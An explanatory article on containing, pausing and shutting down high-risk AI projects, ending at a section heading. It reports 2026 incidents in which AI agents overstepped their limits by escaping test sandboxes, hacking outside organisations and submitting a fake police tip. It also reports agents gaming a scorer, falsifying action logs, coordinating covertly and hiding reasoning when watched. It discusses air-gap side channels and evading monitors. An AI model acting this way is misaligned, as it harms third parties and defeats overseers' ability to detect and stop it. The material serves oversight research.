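# Containing and shutting down high-risk AI development projects

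## What it means to contain or shut down an AI project

A high-risk AI project is an effort to build an AI system that its makers or governments think could cause a catastrophe. Several proposals, including a letter from scientists in October 2026, would confine such work to isolated facilities and stop it if specified warning signs appeared. Containment refers to the barriers that confine the work, such as physical walls, limits on network connections, and rules about which staff may enter. The means of stopping it is popularly called a "kill switch", and bills before the US Congress would require developers to have one. The term covers several acts that differ greatly in what they leave behind.

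### How a model comes into being

To build a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, a company installs many thousands of specialised chips in a data centre, a building that supplies them with power, cooling and fast connections. The company then uses the chips for a training run, a computation that can last for months and that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on its training data. Further training shapes how the model behaves, often by setting it tasks and rewarding success. Training is conspicuous and expensive, but the resulting weights are a set of files that someone could copy in hours. Anyone with a copy can run the model, using far fewer chips than training required.

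A developer can run many copies of a model at once. Engineers call a copy an agent when it is connected to software that lets it use a computer and work through many steps towards a goal. Companies use new models as agents internally before customers get access, to write code, run experiments and take tests of dangerous abilities. Some models never go on sale. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began testing one such research model on 7 May 2026 and had no plan to release it.

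An AI model can be dangerous well before release. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described how a model with wide access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Testing adds another risk, because testers who want to know the most a model can do switch off the safeguards included in the customer version. The model therefore has the fewest restraints at the stage when its developers know the least about it.

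URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* summarises a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, of the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged that those agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", copies running without permission, but could not have made them highly robust against people actively trying to shut them down. Models have improved since then. The judgement about robustness also applies only when someone has noticed the rogue deployment and is trying to stop it.

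### Four acts behind one phrase

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines a kill switch as a means of rapidly shutting down processes that seem to be contributing to a harmful event in progress. Refineries and chemical plants have had such systems for decades. The definition suits an AI incident already under way, but it is of little use to a government that has concluded that a whole line of work is too dangerous to continue.

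| Act | What it does | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Keeps a system and its weights inside a facility while work goes on | Everything, including a running system that staff continue to improve |
| Pause | Halts a training run or other work for a time; the work resumes if conditions are met | The latest saved weights, the team, the chips and a plan to restart |
| Shutdown | Turns off a running system or training run | The weights in storage, the chips and the staff who know how to start it again |
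| Termination | Ends the project itself, so that work does not resume | What the researchers learned, the chips unless someone takes them away, and any copy of the weights that nobody found |

Developers save a model's weights at intervals during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. A pause therefore delays the project and costs money but loses hardly any work. Shutdown deletes nothing either. Only termination has to deal with what the project leaves behind. A company can erase weights and reassign chips, but a team that has built a model will still know how to rebuild it.

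Much of the confusion about kill switches comes from people talking about different acts. In September 2026, Hall put the title question of *What even is an AI kill switch?* to several experts. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, called a local cutoff technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") and a global one almost impossible. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute considered the metaphor of a single switch reductive. These opinions are compatible, because cutting the power to a server in a known location is easy but doesn't stop a copy running elsewhere or prevent the team from starting again.

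### The chain a stop depends on

For an arrangement of this kind to work, five things have to happen:

1. **Isolate.** The barriers keep the system and its weights where people can reach them.
2. **Detect.** Someone, or some monitoring tool, notices that a trigger has occurred. A trigger is a condition fixed in advance whose occurrence is meant to start a stop.
3. **Decide.** The controller, the person or body with authority to order a stop, orders one.
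4. **Carry out.** Staff or machines execute the order on every copy.
5. **Stay stopped.** Nobody restarts the work, openly or quietly, while the danger remains.

Every link has to work, so strength in one does not make up for the absence of another. An excellent off switch does not help if the person on call reads the alert and decides it can wait. Even fairly reliable links make an unreliable chain. If each held nine times in ten, independently of the rest, the whole chain would hold about 59% of the time. This figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real probabilities. In the summer of 2026, one company's agents tested nearly every link.

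### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models were taking a hacking test in an environment that OpenAI had designed to be sealed. They got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. According to a technical report OpenAI later published, the agents ran their own code on 41 server processes in Hugging Face's production system, downloaded four private code repositories and accessed limited internal data. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

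Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that communicated on an improvised message board, although they should have had no contact with one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents ran on the research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

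The motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked in order to fool it, because many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way. The agents assumed that the scorer would read the record of their actions for signs of cheating, but OpenAI used no scorer that did this.

OpenAI's timeline shows failures in both isolation and the decision about whether to stop the hacking test. Isolation had been failing since the spring. By 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet and were leaving one another notes, and an internal team saw some of this at about the time it happened. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the test. Detection had more or less worked, but the on-call staff wrongly advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

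A second alert, on 5 July, led to a fuller investigation. OpenAI took the compromised system offline, paused a number of tests, repaired the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating. OpenAI had wiped the old message board, but by the following evening agents had created a new one. Those agents had gone through training while the earlier board existed, which suggests that by keeping the weights through the pause, OpenAI also preserved the agents' habit of communicating this way.

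Nobody at OpenAI ordered an end to the attack, because nobody there knew about it. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an external process had killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. On 19 July, separate activity by agents inside OpenAI's systems alerted its staff, who connected the two events a day later.

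From then on the stop went fairly well. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July. By 23 July it had shut down all work that used the family of research models and locked away their weights, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the model at issue and its derivatives. But a stop covers only the copies that staff have identified, and on 29 July OpenAI was still shutting down one more checkpoint from the same family that staff had only just identified.

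In the terms used here, this was a shutdown followed by a pause. OpenAI moved the weights into restricted storage but did not say it would destroy them, and it lets models back into use case by case. It also delayed the release of its next model, Astra, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, and conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Responders must now pause the activity by default unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The alarm of 27 June was real and the responders knew its cause, so the new rule would have required them to stop the test.

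### Other companies' incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted its rivals to check their own records. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and halted all its hacking tests the same day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. A week later it announced that its models had hacked three outside organisations during testing (Chan, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). The earliest incident dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Meta and Google also disclosed cases of their own.

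On 9 October Anthropic reported more incidents, which were milder and more varied. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to federal, state and local government agencies. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company described most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that when Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. In one test an unreleased model submitted a real government form when it should have filled in a practice copy.

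The case that drew the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it sent Philadelphia's police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information but did not cover submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September, and the police called the two-month delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

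Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all these cases minimal, and nothing public contradicts it. The delay is more worrying, because a monitor that takes ten weeks to detect a false police report would be of little use against anything fast. Anthropic responded by cutting live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the restriction will last until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Because it has a stated test for resuming, the restriction is a pause in the strict sense.

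### Loss of control or bad engineering

Loss of control means that people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system. Some observers think this has already happened on a small scale. In *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, Millar (2026) writes that OpenAI admitted it had lost control of a model in the July break-in. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, disagrees entirely. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he says the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and calls the sandboxes, the sealed environments for testing, "leaky and horribly designed". He considers such incidents totally preventable. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also held OpenAI's management responsible.

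LeCun is largely right about the sandboxes. OpenAI's report acknowledges that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but those safeguards were off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a search of the company's recent internal tests found that its models had made use of faulty sandbox settings, but found no case of a model breaking through a sandbox's boundary to reach outside systems.

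The evidence gives much less support to the claim that the agents did as they were asked. Their instructions were to use one specified weakness and no other. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and unethical, and joined it anyway. Some worked on ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified entries, apparently trials of the technique. In September, Anthropic assessed its own incidents and identified two recurring faults in Claude: it tended to explain away evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. A better sandbox would contain a model with those faults but would not correct them.

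Still, the incidents fall well short of the loss of control that people usually fear. The agents were trying to get a passing score. When they reasoned about falsifying records, their concern was the automatic scorer, not their human overseers, at least in the transcripts the investigators checked. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of them noted this and waited. OpenAI could shut the models down once it tried. But for several days in July it was not constraining its agents, which counts as a loss of control by the definition above. That loss was local and temporary, and it happened mainly because nobody was monitoring the agents.

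The two camps disagree about whether engineers can keep up with more capable models. LeCun expects competent engineering to be enough. Those who see an early loss of control expect such models to find gaps faster than engineers close them, and the July incident offers some support for this view, since the agents got around the repairs in about a day. The disagreement matters less than it seems to for anyone planning an isolated facility, because on either view one of the world's best-funded AI companies failed to keep its agents inside the contained environment it had built for them. More evidence could narrow the dispute. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR has asked companies to log such incidents and open the most serious to independent investigators, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident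 METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

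## Isolated facilities for AI development

Plans for isolating dangerous AI work began with a container for laboratory tests and expanded within a decade to include treaty organisations and national projects. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) asked how a research team could safely test artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, published an essay in the Financial Times that, according to Longreads' summary, urged companies to slow the race to AGI and accept some government oversight. The essay also described "the Island", a sealed enclave that would be the only legal place to build such systems. Six months later, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) developed a similar idea into a proposal for an organisation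 founded by treaty.

Two American versions followed in 2025. Harris and Harris (2025), who run Gladstone AI, a firm that works on AI and national security, asked in *America's Superintelligence Project* how the US could build and guard superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every task. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, assumed that the US government had already taken over AGI development and asked how to make the resulting project less dangerous.

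| Proposal | Who runs it | What is isolated | What may leave | Work outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babcock and colleagues | The research team | The software and machines used in a test | Outputs the team allows, fewer as the system grows more capable | Carries on |
| Hogarth's Island | An intergovernmental body | A whole facility | Systems proved safe | Illegal |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Member states, under a treaty | The world's only advanced AI facility | Checked scientific results, and later safe systems | Illegal above a limit on computing power |
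| Harris and Harris | AI companies, under US government supervision | New data centres and research offices | Models the project can sell securely | The US actively delays China's |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | The US government | Air-gapped data centres | Models that a board has cleared for wider access | Possibly starved of chips |

### From a test container to a national project

Babcock and colleagues start with the example of a program that learns to play Super Mario Brothers for the highest possible score. Human players already exploit bugs in the game to skip levels and even to run their own code. A clever enough program would find the same bugs and look for more in the software around the game, and it might end up running code on the server. It could do this without malice, just by trying to raise its score. Testing whether a system is dangerous can therefore be dangerous too.

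Besides blocking the internet, their container should therefore protect logs from tampering and include automatic checks that halt the system and that the system cannot remove. Researchers should be able to rerun a test exactly and return the hardware to a clean state afterwards. Tests that run side by side should have no way to communicate. In 2026, OpenAI's set-up failed to block either such communication or internet access.

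Babcock and colleagues also classify containment measures by how much they burden developers. A light measure is about as burdensome as adopting a software library, while a heavy one severely hinders the work. In 2016 they thought that researchers neither needed nor would accept anything beyond light measures, but every later proposal in the table is heavy.

Hogarth wanted to remove the profit motive from the work, and cited CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a precedent. Products could leave the Island only after their makers had proved them safe, which is a very demanding condition. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its next stage) for models much more advanced than those of 2025.

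MAGIC adds details that the Island proposal left vague. Member states would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power outside the facility and require cloud companies to enforce the limit. They would also track advanced chips and deny them to countries that didn't join or broke the rules. Work on narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, would continue as before. Inside the facility, researchers would start with models at the 2023 level, try to make them provably safe, and build slightly stronger ones only if they succeeded. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

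The weak point is the limit on computing power, which works only while computing power remains a good guide to what a model can do. As algorithms improve, smaller training runs can produce equally capable models. Hausenloy and colleagues recognize this and would lower the limit over time, which would mean policing ever smaller computers. They do not address whether states would agree to any of this.

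Harris and Harris want the US to build superintelligence before China does, and they rule out a shared facility. They interviewed more than 100 people, including special forces veterans, intelligence professionals and researchers at the leading AI companies. Under their plan, a government department, probably Energy, would supervise the project. The companies would do the daily work, because most of the energy, defence and security specialists they consulted, some of them government employees, doubted that the government could. Most of the interviewees are anonymous and whole paragraphs are redacted, so outsiders cannot check many of the most alarming claims.

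Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US should centralise. She points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct scarce supplies and compel companies to take defence contracts. A president who used it to control the supply of computing power might stop anyone else from training a frontier model without a formal ban, although she notes that lawyers dispute how far the act reaches.

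### The layers of isolation

Harris and Harris propose building AI development facilities on undeveloped land far from any city. A remote site is harder for spies to watch or infiltrate, and an attack on it would hurt fewer bystanders. In a city, an eavesdropper with a laser microphone can hide among ordinary offices. They toured a working data centre with former special forces operators, one of whom estimated that an attacker could destroy a key component for less than $20,000. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. The building had cost about $2 billion, and a fix would cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

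**Power.** A frontier training site can use as much electricity as a large city. Harris and Harris think that gas turbines could supply three to five gigawatts at one site fairly quickly if the government waived environmental rules. Most substations, however, contain Chinese-made parts that an adversary could use for sabotage. Everyone they asked also agreed that a site using this much power could not be kept secret. Splitting the computers among smaller campuses would not help, because the intelligence specialists they consulted considered the cables between campuses too easy to attack.

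An air gap, the absence of any connection between a facility's computers and outside networks, is harder to maintain than it sounds. Babcock and colleagues warn that developers may connect the computers to get around a technical problem, and that an AI system could signal to an outside listener by varying its computations to change the hardware's radio emissions. Spies can also read stray signals without the model's help. Harris and Harris watched a demonstration in which an attacker worked out the architecture of a small AI model purely from the power its hardware drew. Shielding and distance reduce such leaks, but architects have to include them in the original design because a finished data centre is very hard to convert.

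Every server has a small controller that monitors temperature and voltage, can read the server's most basic software, and keeps running when the server is off. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of the world's supply of these controllers, so it is an obvious target for anyone who wants a backdoor into an isolated facility. A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that only full control of the supply chain, from the mine to the final installation, guarantees safety. The US lacks that control because its AI chip supply runs through Taiwan.

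MAGIC's scientists would each see only part of the work. They would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", risk prison if they disclosed secrets, and promise not to do similar work after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as proof that a very large workforce can keep a secret. The example is awkward because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union while working there.

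**Outputs.** Someone has to check everything that leaves the facility, including research findings. If MAGIC's scientists learned how to get the same ability out of a smaller model, the discovery would serve safety inside the facility, but a company could use it to make the largest existing models far more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose vetting research before sharing it, even with member states.

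*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor, a system that runs a program in a confined space and controls what it can reach. The design aims to keep a trained model from escaping, by accident or by intent, and from studying its enclosure for a way out. If the software and network layers fail, staff can fall back on physical measures. The mildest cuts the power and unplugs the cables, which staff can later reconnect. A harsher one damages the cables so that staff must replace them by hand, and the last destroys the machines and the building's equipment with fire, water or an electromagnetic pulse. The design covers models in use but not the training run that produces them.

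### The letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a group of scientists published an open letter on containment. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* put the number of signatories that day at more than 200. A later report by dpa-AFX gave 463, from 34 countries, and by 19 October the list had 499 names, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared LeCun's Turing Award, and Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard textbook on AI. The letter concerns "cyber-capable" models, those able to find and exploit weaknesses in software, and it makes three recommendations:

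1. Organisations that develop, deploy or test such models should adopt high-assurance containment immediately, and should start by air-gapping them.
2. Governments and experts should create an international body to set standards for safer ways of giving models outside access. The same body would record containment failures.
3. Organisations must report security incidents that involve a containment failure to this body, and the reports should eventually become public.

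This is a much smaller request than MAGIC, since the work would stay with the companies that do it now. The signatories treat the air gap as a starting point until somebody standardises a better method. The scope of the request is less clear, because NDTV describes it as being about testing, but the recommendation also covers deployment. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, took part in the July break-in, so on a literal reading the leading commercial models would have to go offline. The signatories probably don't expect that. InfoCom reports that they ask developers of models that stay connected to weigh the actions they permit against how hard the model's behaviour is to predict.

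LeCun did not sign, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), but the letter partly supports his complaint about bad engineering. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that the letter calls some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed, also thinks simple steps such as disconnecting the test environment would have prevented some of the breaches. In Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026), he compares the proposed register to air accident investigations, from which the whole industry learns. Unlike LeCun, the signatories want more research on making models behave predictably, because they do not trust barriers alone.

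The letter is not binding. A few weeks earlier, six large AI and chip companies had signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures, which has no formal means of enforcement. The letter's signatories consider voluntary promises insufficient. Just before the letter appeared, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the bloc's existing AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems.

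### What an air gap stops, and what gets past it

A real air gap would have prevented the worst of the 2026 incidents, which depended on internet access. The Claude models that hacked three companies had that access because a partner's test environment had stayed online by mistake. An air gap also removes an outside hacker's easiest way in. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* estimates that making computer security strong enough for robust containment will probably take years, while AI capabilities advance much faster. Disconnecting computers from the internet can give developers more time for that work, and it is one of the few measures a company could take this week.

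An air gap does little to control what an AI system does inside the facility. Babcock and colleagues call an air gap "not sufficient" because a disconnected system can still tamper with test data or with the hardware it runs on. Staff might then approve a dangerous model based on false records like those OpenAI's agents tried out.

People cross the air gap every day, and a model might persuade one of them to help it. The evidence usually cited is a set of role-playing games devised by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who played an AI in a box and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing him. He persuaded some gatekeepers, although they stood to gain money by refusing, and other players later repeated the result. These were informal games with no real disaster at stake, so they show that such persuasion is possible but not how often it would work. Babcock and colleagues conclude that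 nobody should hold a two-way conversation with an untrusted system above some level of intelligence. Harris and Harris would forbid anyone to use a sufficiently persuasive model alone.

Outsiders can also bribe or threaten staff. Harris and Harris report that China's security services pressure researchers through their relatives in China. Vetting reduces this risk, but no screening process reliably identifies who will later give in to a threat.

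Harmful outputs are a harder problem, because a facility exists to produce things that people will use outside it. Hogarth's essay retells a thought experiment of Russell's in which the UN asks an AGI to make the oceans less acidic. The UN knows that a badly worded request is dangerous, so it requires the by-products to be non-toxic and harmless to fish. The system designs a catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. An air gap would not prevent this, because people would carry the recipe out of the building and make the catalyst themselves. The example illustrates why it is difficult to review outputs before they leave the facility, since reviewers have to find the flaw in a result that they could not have produced.

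One way to reduce the risk of leaks is to restrict what an AI system can output. A clever system that can produce images could hide a message in one, or code that attacks the program displaying it. A system that can only answer a few multiple-choice questions has little room to hide anything from its reviewers, but it would be of little use, and researchers would learn much less from it.

An insider could still steal model weights from an isolated facility. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two security flaws that together would have let an employee access the company's most valuable weights and copy them out unnoticed. The claim rests on this one anonymous source, who did not know whether OpenAI had since fixed the flaws. An air gap would force such a thief to carry a storage device past the guards, which is difficult, but intelligence services have experience with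 this. Closing the facility would not disable a copy that had already been stolen.

Ideas are even easier to take out of a facility. Researchers at the leading companies told Harris and Harris that a single insight could let a rival train a frontier model ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. An adversary can also disable the secure site through sabotage, so that its owner must either stop or move the work to a less secure site, where the weights are easier to steal. For this reason, Harris and Harris reject the hope of a perfectly secure site and would pair the project with offensive operations against foreign spies from the first day.

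An air gap also makes it harder for the people in charge to shut a model down. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that an air-gapped data centre rules out a remote shutdown device, so someone inside has to carry out any order to stop. That person might be slow, absent or under the model's influence.

Harris and Harris do not expect any container to hold a superintelligence with its own goals for long. They still want containment because, before superintelligence is developed, it could stop a model from copying out its weights, and catching a model in the attempt would be a valuable warning. That seems the right way to think about an air gap. It makes escape harder and easier to detect, but detection helps only if somebody acts on the warning.

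### What isolation costs

Researchers in a sealed building work more slowly. AI companies depend heavily on free software from the internet, and in an air-gapped facility someone would have to inspect each package and carry it in. Harris and Harris suggest that the government help pay for tools that make such work less tedious, because they fear that too much security, as well as too little, could mean losing to China. Isolation also cuts scientists off from colleagues who might notice their mistakes. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a variety of independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one central institution.

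Isolation also makes testing less informative. According to the same source, some abilities of current models became evident only after millions of people had used them. Developers in a sealed facility would lose that information. They could build an imitation of the internet, but models can sometimes tell a test from real use, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a model might deliberately underperform or hide its aims during testing. Good behaviour in the facility would then be poor evidence of how the model would behave outside. Models can also mistake real use for a test, as Claude did in Anthropic's incidents when it took the real internet for an imitation.

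Isolation also makes AI development harder to fund, because a company pays for its next model partly with revenue from the last one, and an air-gapped model has no customers. Harris and Harris put the large cloud companies' expected spending on infrastructure in 2025 at $300 billion, most of it for AI. That is almost a fifth of the US government's discretionary budget, and a secure project would cost significantly more. They propose that investors keep a share of the profits from any model the project can sell securely, while the government pays for security, control and oversight. But selling a model means connecting it to customers, so a project that depends on sales would have a financial reason to declare its models safe enough to connect, which is the pressure Hogarth wanted to remove.

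A nationalised project would probably also lose foreign staff. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at the leading American companies were born abroad, and that many are Chinese citizens. Harris and Harris recommend extending an existing programme that lets US national laboratories hire foreigners and give them limited access. They also think that many researchers see the work as a calling and would accept a remote site and constant surveillance. They may be right, but a researcher who cannot get clearance does not have that option and may take their skills elsewhere.

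### One project or several

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues against nationalisation in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* (2026). He wrote after Anthropic withheld Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, from general release. Ball accepts that such a model is a weapon, but says it is also the next major advance in business software, and the US will benefit only if firms throughout the economy adopt it. He thinks a government project would stifle the industry, struggle to employ foreign researchers and have less access to private capital. He doubts that taxpayers who already dislike privately funded data centres would spend hundreds of billions on public ones. He wants companies to disclose the gravest risks and let independent organisations inspect their safeguards.

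Ball's strongest arguments are about staff and money, and much of the evidence for them comes from Harris and Harris, who favour a national effort. The inspections are less convincing as a substitute for containment, because the outside investigators of the July break-in learned a great deal but arrived after it was over. Hausenloy and colleagues anticipated this objection in 2023. They argue that a model can gain dangerous abilities during training, so someone has to watch the run constantly and be able to abort it, which is much easier at one site than at many. Bengio takes a position between the two. In an interview with Fortune (2026), he called for an agency in charge of high-stakes decisions about AI, backed by an international commitment, but did not ask for the state to own the work.

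The best argument for a single project is that it could stop without losing to a domestic competitor. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's 2024 safety policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was pulling ahead. A single project would have no domestic rival to justify that exception, and the same limits would apply to everyone.

But a national monopoly ends only the race between domestic developers. Harris and Harris expect China to learn of an American project at once, speed up its own and try to sabotage the American one, and they advise the US to sabotage China's project too. The project's leaders would then hear that any pause helps Beijing. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's haste on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. She would therefore keep those who assess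 foreign rivals strictly separate from the people building the system, so that nobody can exaggerate a threat to justify going faster.

MAGIC would also end the race between states if both the US and China joined and neither cheated. That version of the monopoly would relieve race pressure the most, but it is also the hardest to set up. No national security professional whom Harris and Harris spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, and the chips that might let each side verify the other's compliance were still years away in 2025. Bengio draws the opposite lesson from the rivalry and told Fortune that a meaningful global response has to include an agreement with China.

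The other objection is that such a project could concentrate power. Harris and Harris support a national effort but warn that a handful of people could end up in command of the most powerful technology ever made, and that ordinary checks and balances were not designed for this. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes planning for an attempted coup from inside the project. Ball warns that a licensing agency for AI would have too much authority for one body. His concern would apply more strongly to an institution that also built the systems.

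Leaving the work with companies does not spread that power very far, since only a few of them can train a frontier model, but rivals, courts and a government remain outside each company, all with some reason to object. A single state project would combine the regulator with the developer and remove the competitors, so the people inside would have to restrain themselves. As a compromise, Hausenloy and colleagues propose a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. One group could then catch another's errors without a commercial race, but there would be more sites to secure.

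## What would trigger a stop

Isolation gives the people in charge more time to react, but they still need to know what to react to. Most proposals settle this in advance with an if-then commitment. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, gives the general form: if a model has a certain capability, the developer delays release or further development until certain protections are in place.

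In the primer's main example, the "if" is a model's ability to coach a malicious user well enough to give him a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Once a model has this tripwire capability, the developer may release it only in a form that reliably withholds such advice, even from determined users, and may store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to reach the weights. A developer that cannot do both should not even keep the model. In practice, the developer would probably have to pause as soon as warning signs appeared, before the model reached the tripwire.

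Much of this rule's appeal is that people can agree on it even if they disagree about how soon such a model will arrive. But it is difficult to establish that its condition has been met. Developers and governments could monitor the computation used in training, the results of capability tests, the system's behaviour, security breaches, or the speed at which AI is automating AI research, but these are all indirect measures of danger.

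### Computation and capability tests

Computation is the easiest trigger to measure because a developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will need before it starts. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to notify the government of runs above 10^26 operations, a rule that lasted until January 2025. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, in 2025 OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling of "effective compute", which counts efficiency gains as extra computation. Anthropic's framework called for them at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase.

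The adjustment is necessary because a limit on raw computing power, like MAGIC's, goes out of date as algorithms improve. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimated in August 2026 that training efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 next year. But effective compute is an estimate that depends on the developer's judgment of how much its own algorithms have improved, which outsiders can't easily check.

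Capability tests measure the dangers people fear more directly. Testers ask the model to do something dangerous, or a harmless stand-in for it, and score the result. Many tests are too easy to be useful as triggers. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that OpenAI's sample tests for weapons could only establish whether a model was still in the lowest risk category. She wants "limit evals" that would detect the ability to cause large-scale damage, such as guiding an amateur through every step of designing and using a bioweapon. These would be expensive to run and would need a pass mark. In 2025 she found that xAI was the only company to have named the tests it would use, but it had not decided which scores would lead to which response.

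A model can also make a test unreliable by recognizing it. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, a podcast transcript from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and covers AI risk, reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

Hastings-Woodhouse allows for such errors by setting the threshold for reporting a capability well below the threshold for stopping. She also proposes pausing work on more capable models if it becomes clear that nobody can develop reliable tests in time, even if nothing else has triggered a stop. This seems right, although it is hard to imagine a project's leaders agreeing on when that had become clear.

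### Behaviour and security breaches

A behavioural trigger responds to what a system does, such as trying to break out of its training environment or manipulating its overseers, so nobody has to predict which capability will matter. OpenAI's agents showed such behaviour for weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. The drawback is that the trigger works only after the behaviour occurs, and a sufficiently capable system might succeed at its first serious attempt. One of IFP's illustrative thresholds for misalignment is an incident or series of incidents that causes a set amount of harm, so it would be met only after the harm was done.

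Monitoring also gets harder when models conceal what they are doing. Developers often look for signs of trouble in a model's chain of thought, a written log of its reasoning. According to 80,000 Hours, Astra wrote much less in its log when testers told it that someone was reading. Staff can also explain away the warning signs they do see, as OpenAI's staff did in June. A behavioural trigger therefore works best as a short list of acts by the model, any of which requires staff to stop work before they discuss it.

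A security breach is evidence of weak security and may have nothing to do with how dangerous the model is. Stopping makes sense while an intruder may still have access or is copying the model's weights, but not after the weights have been stolen.

A stop rule needs a narrower trigger than the discovery of any security weakness. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems by the end of November 2026. Stopping work for each one would have shut the company down. Confirmed outside access to the weights is a more practical trigger, but a rival could then delay the project by gaining access and letting the intrusion be discovered.

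If the controller is outside the company, someone also has to report the breach. California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, but IFP notes that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July break-in.

### The speed of AI research

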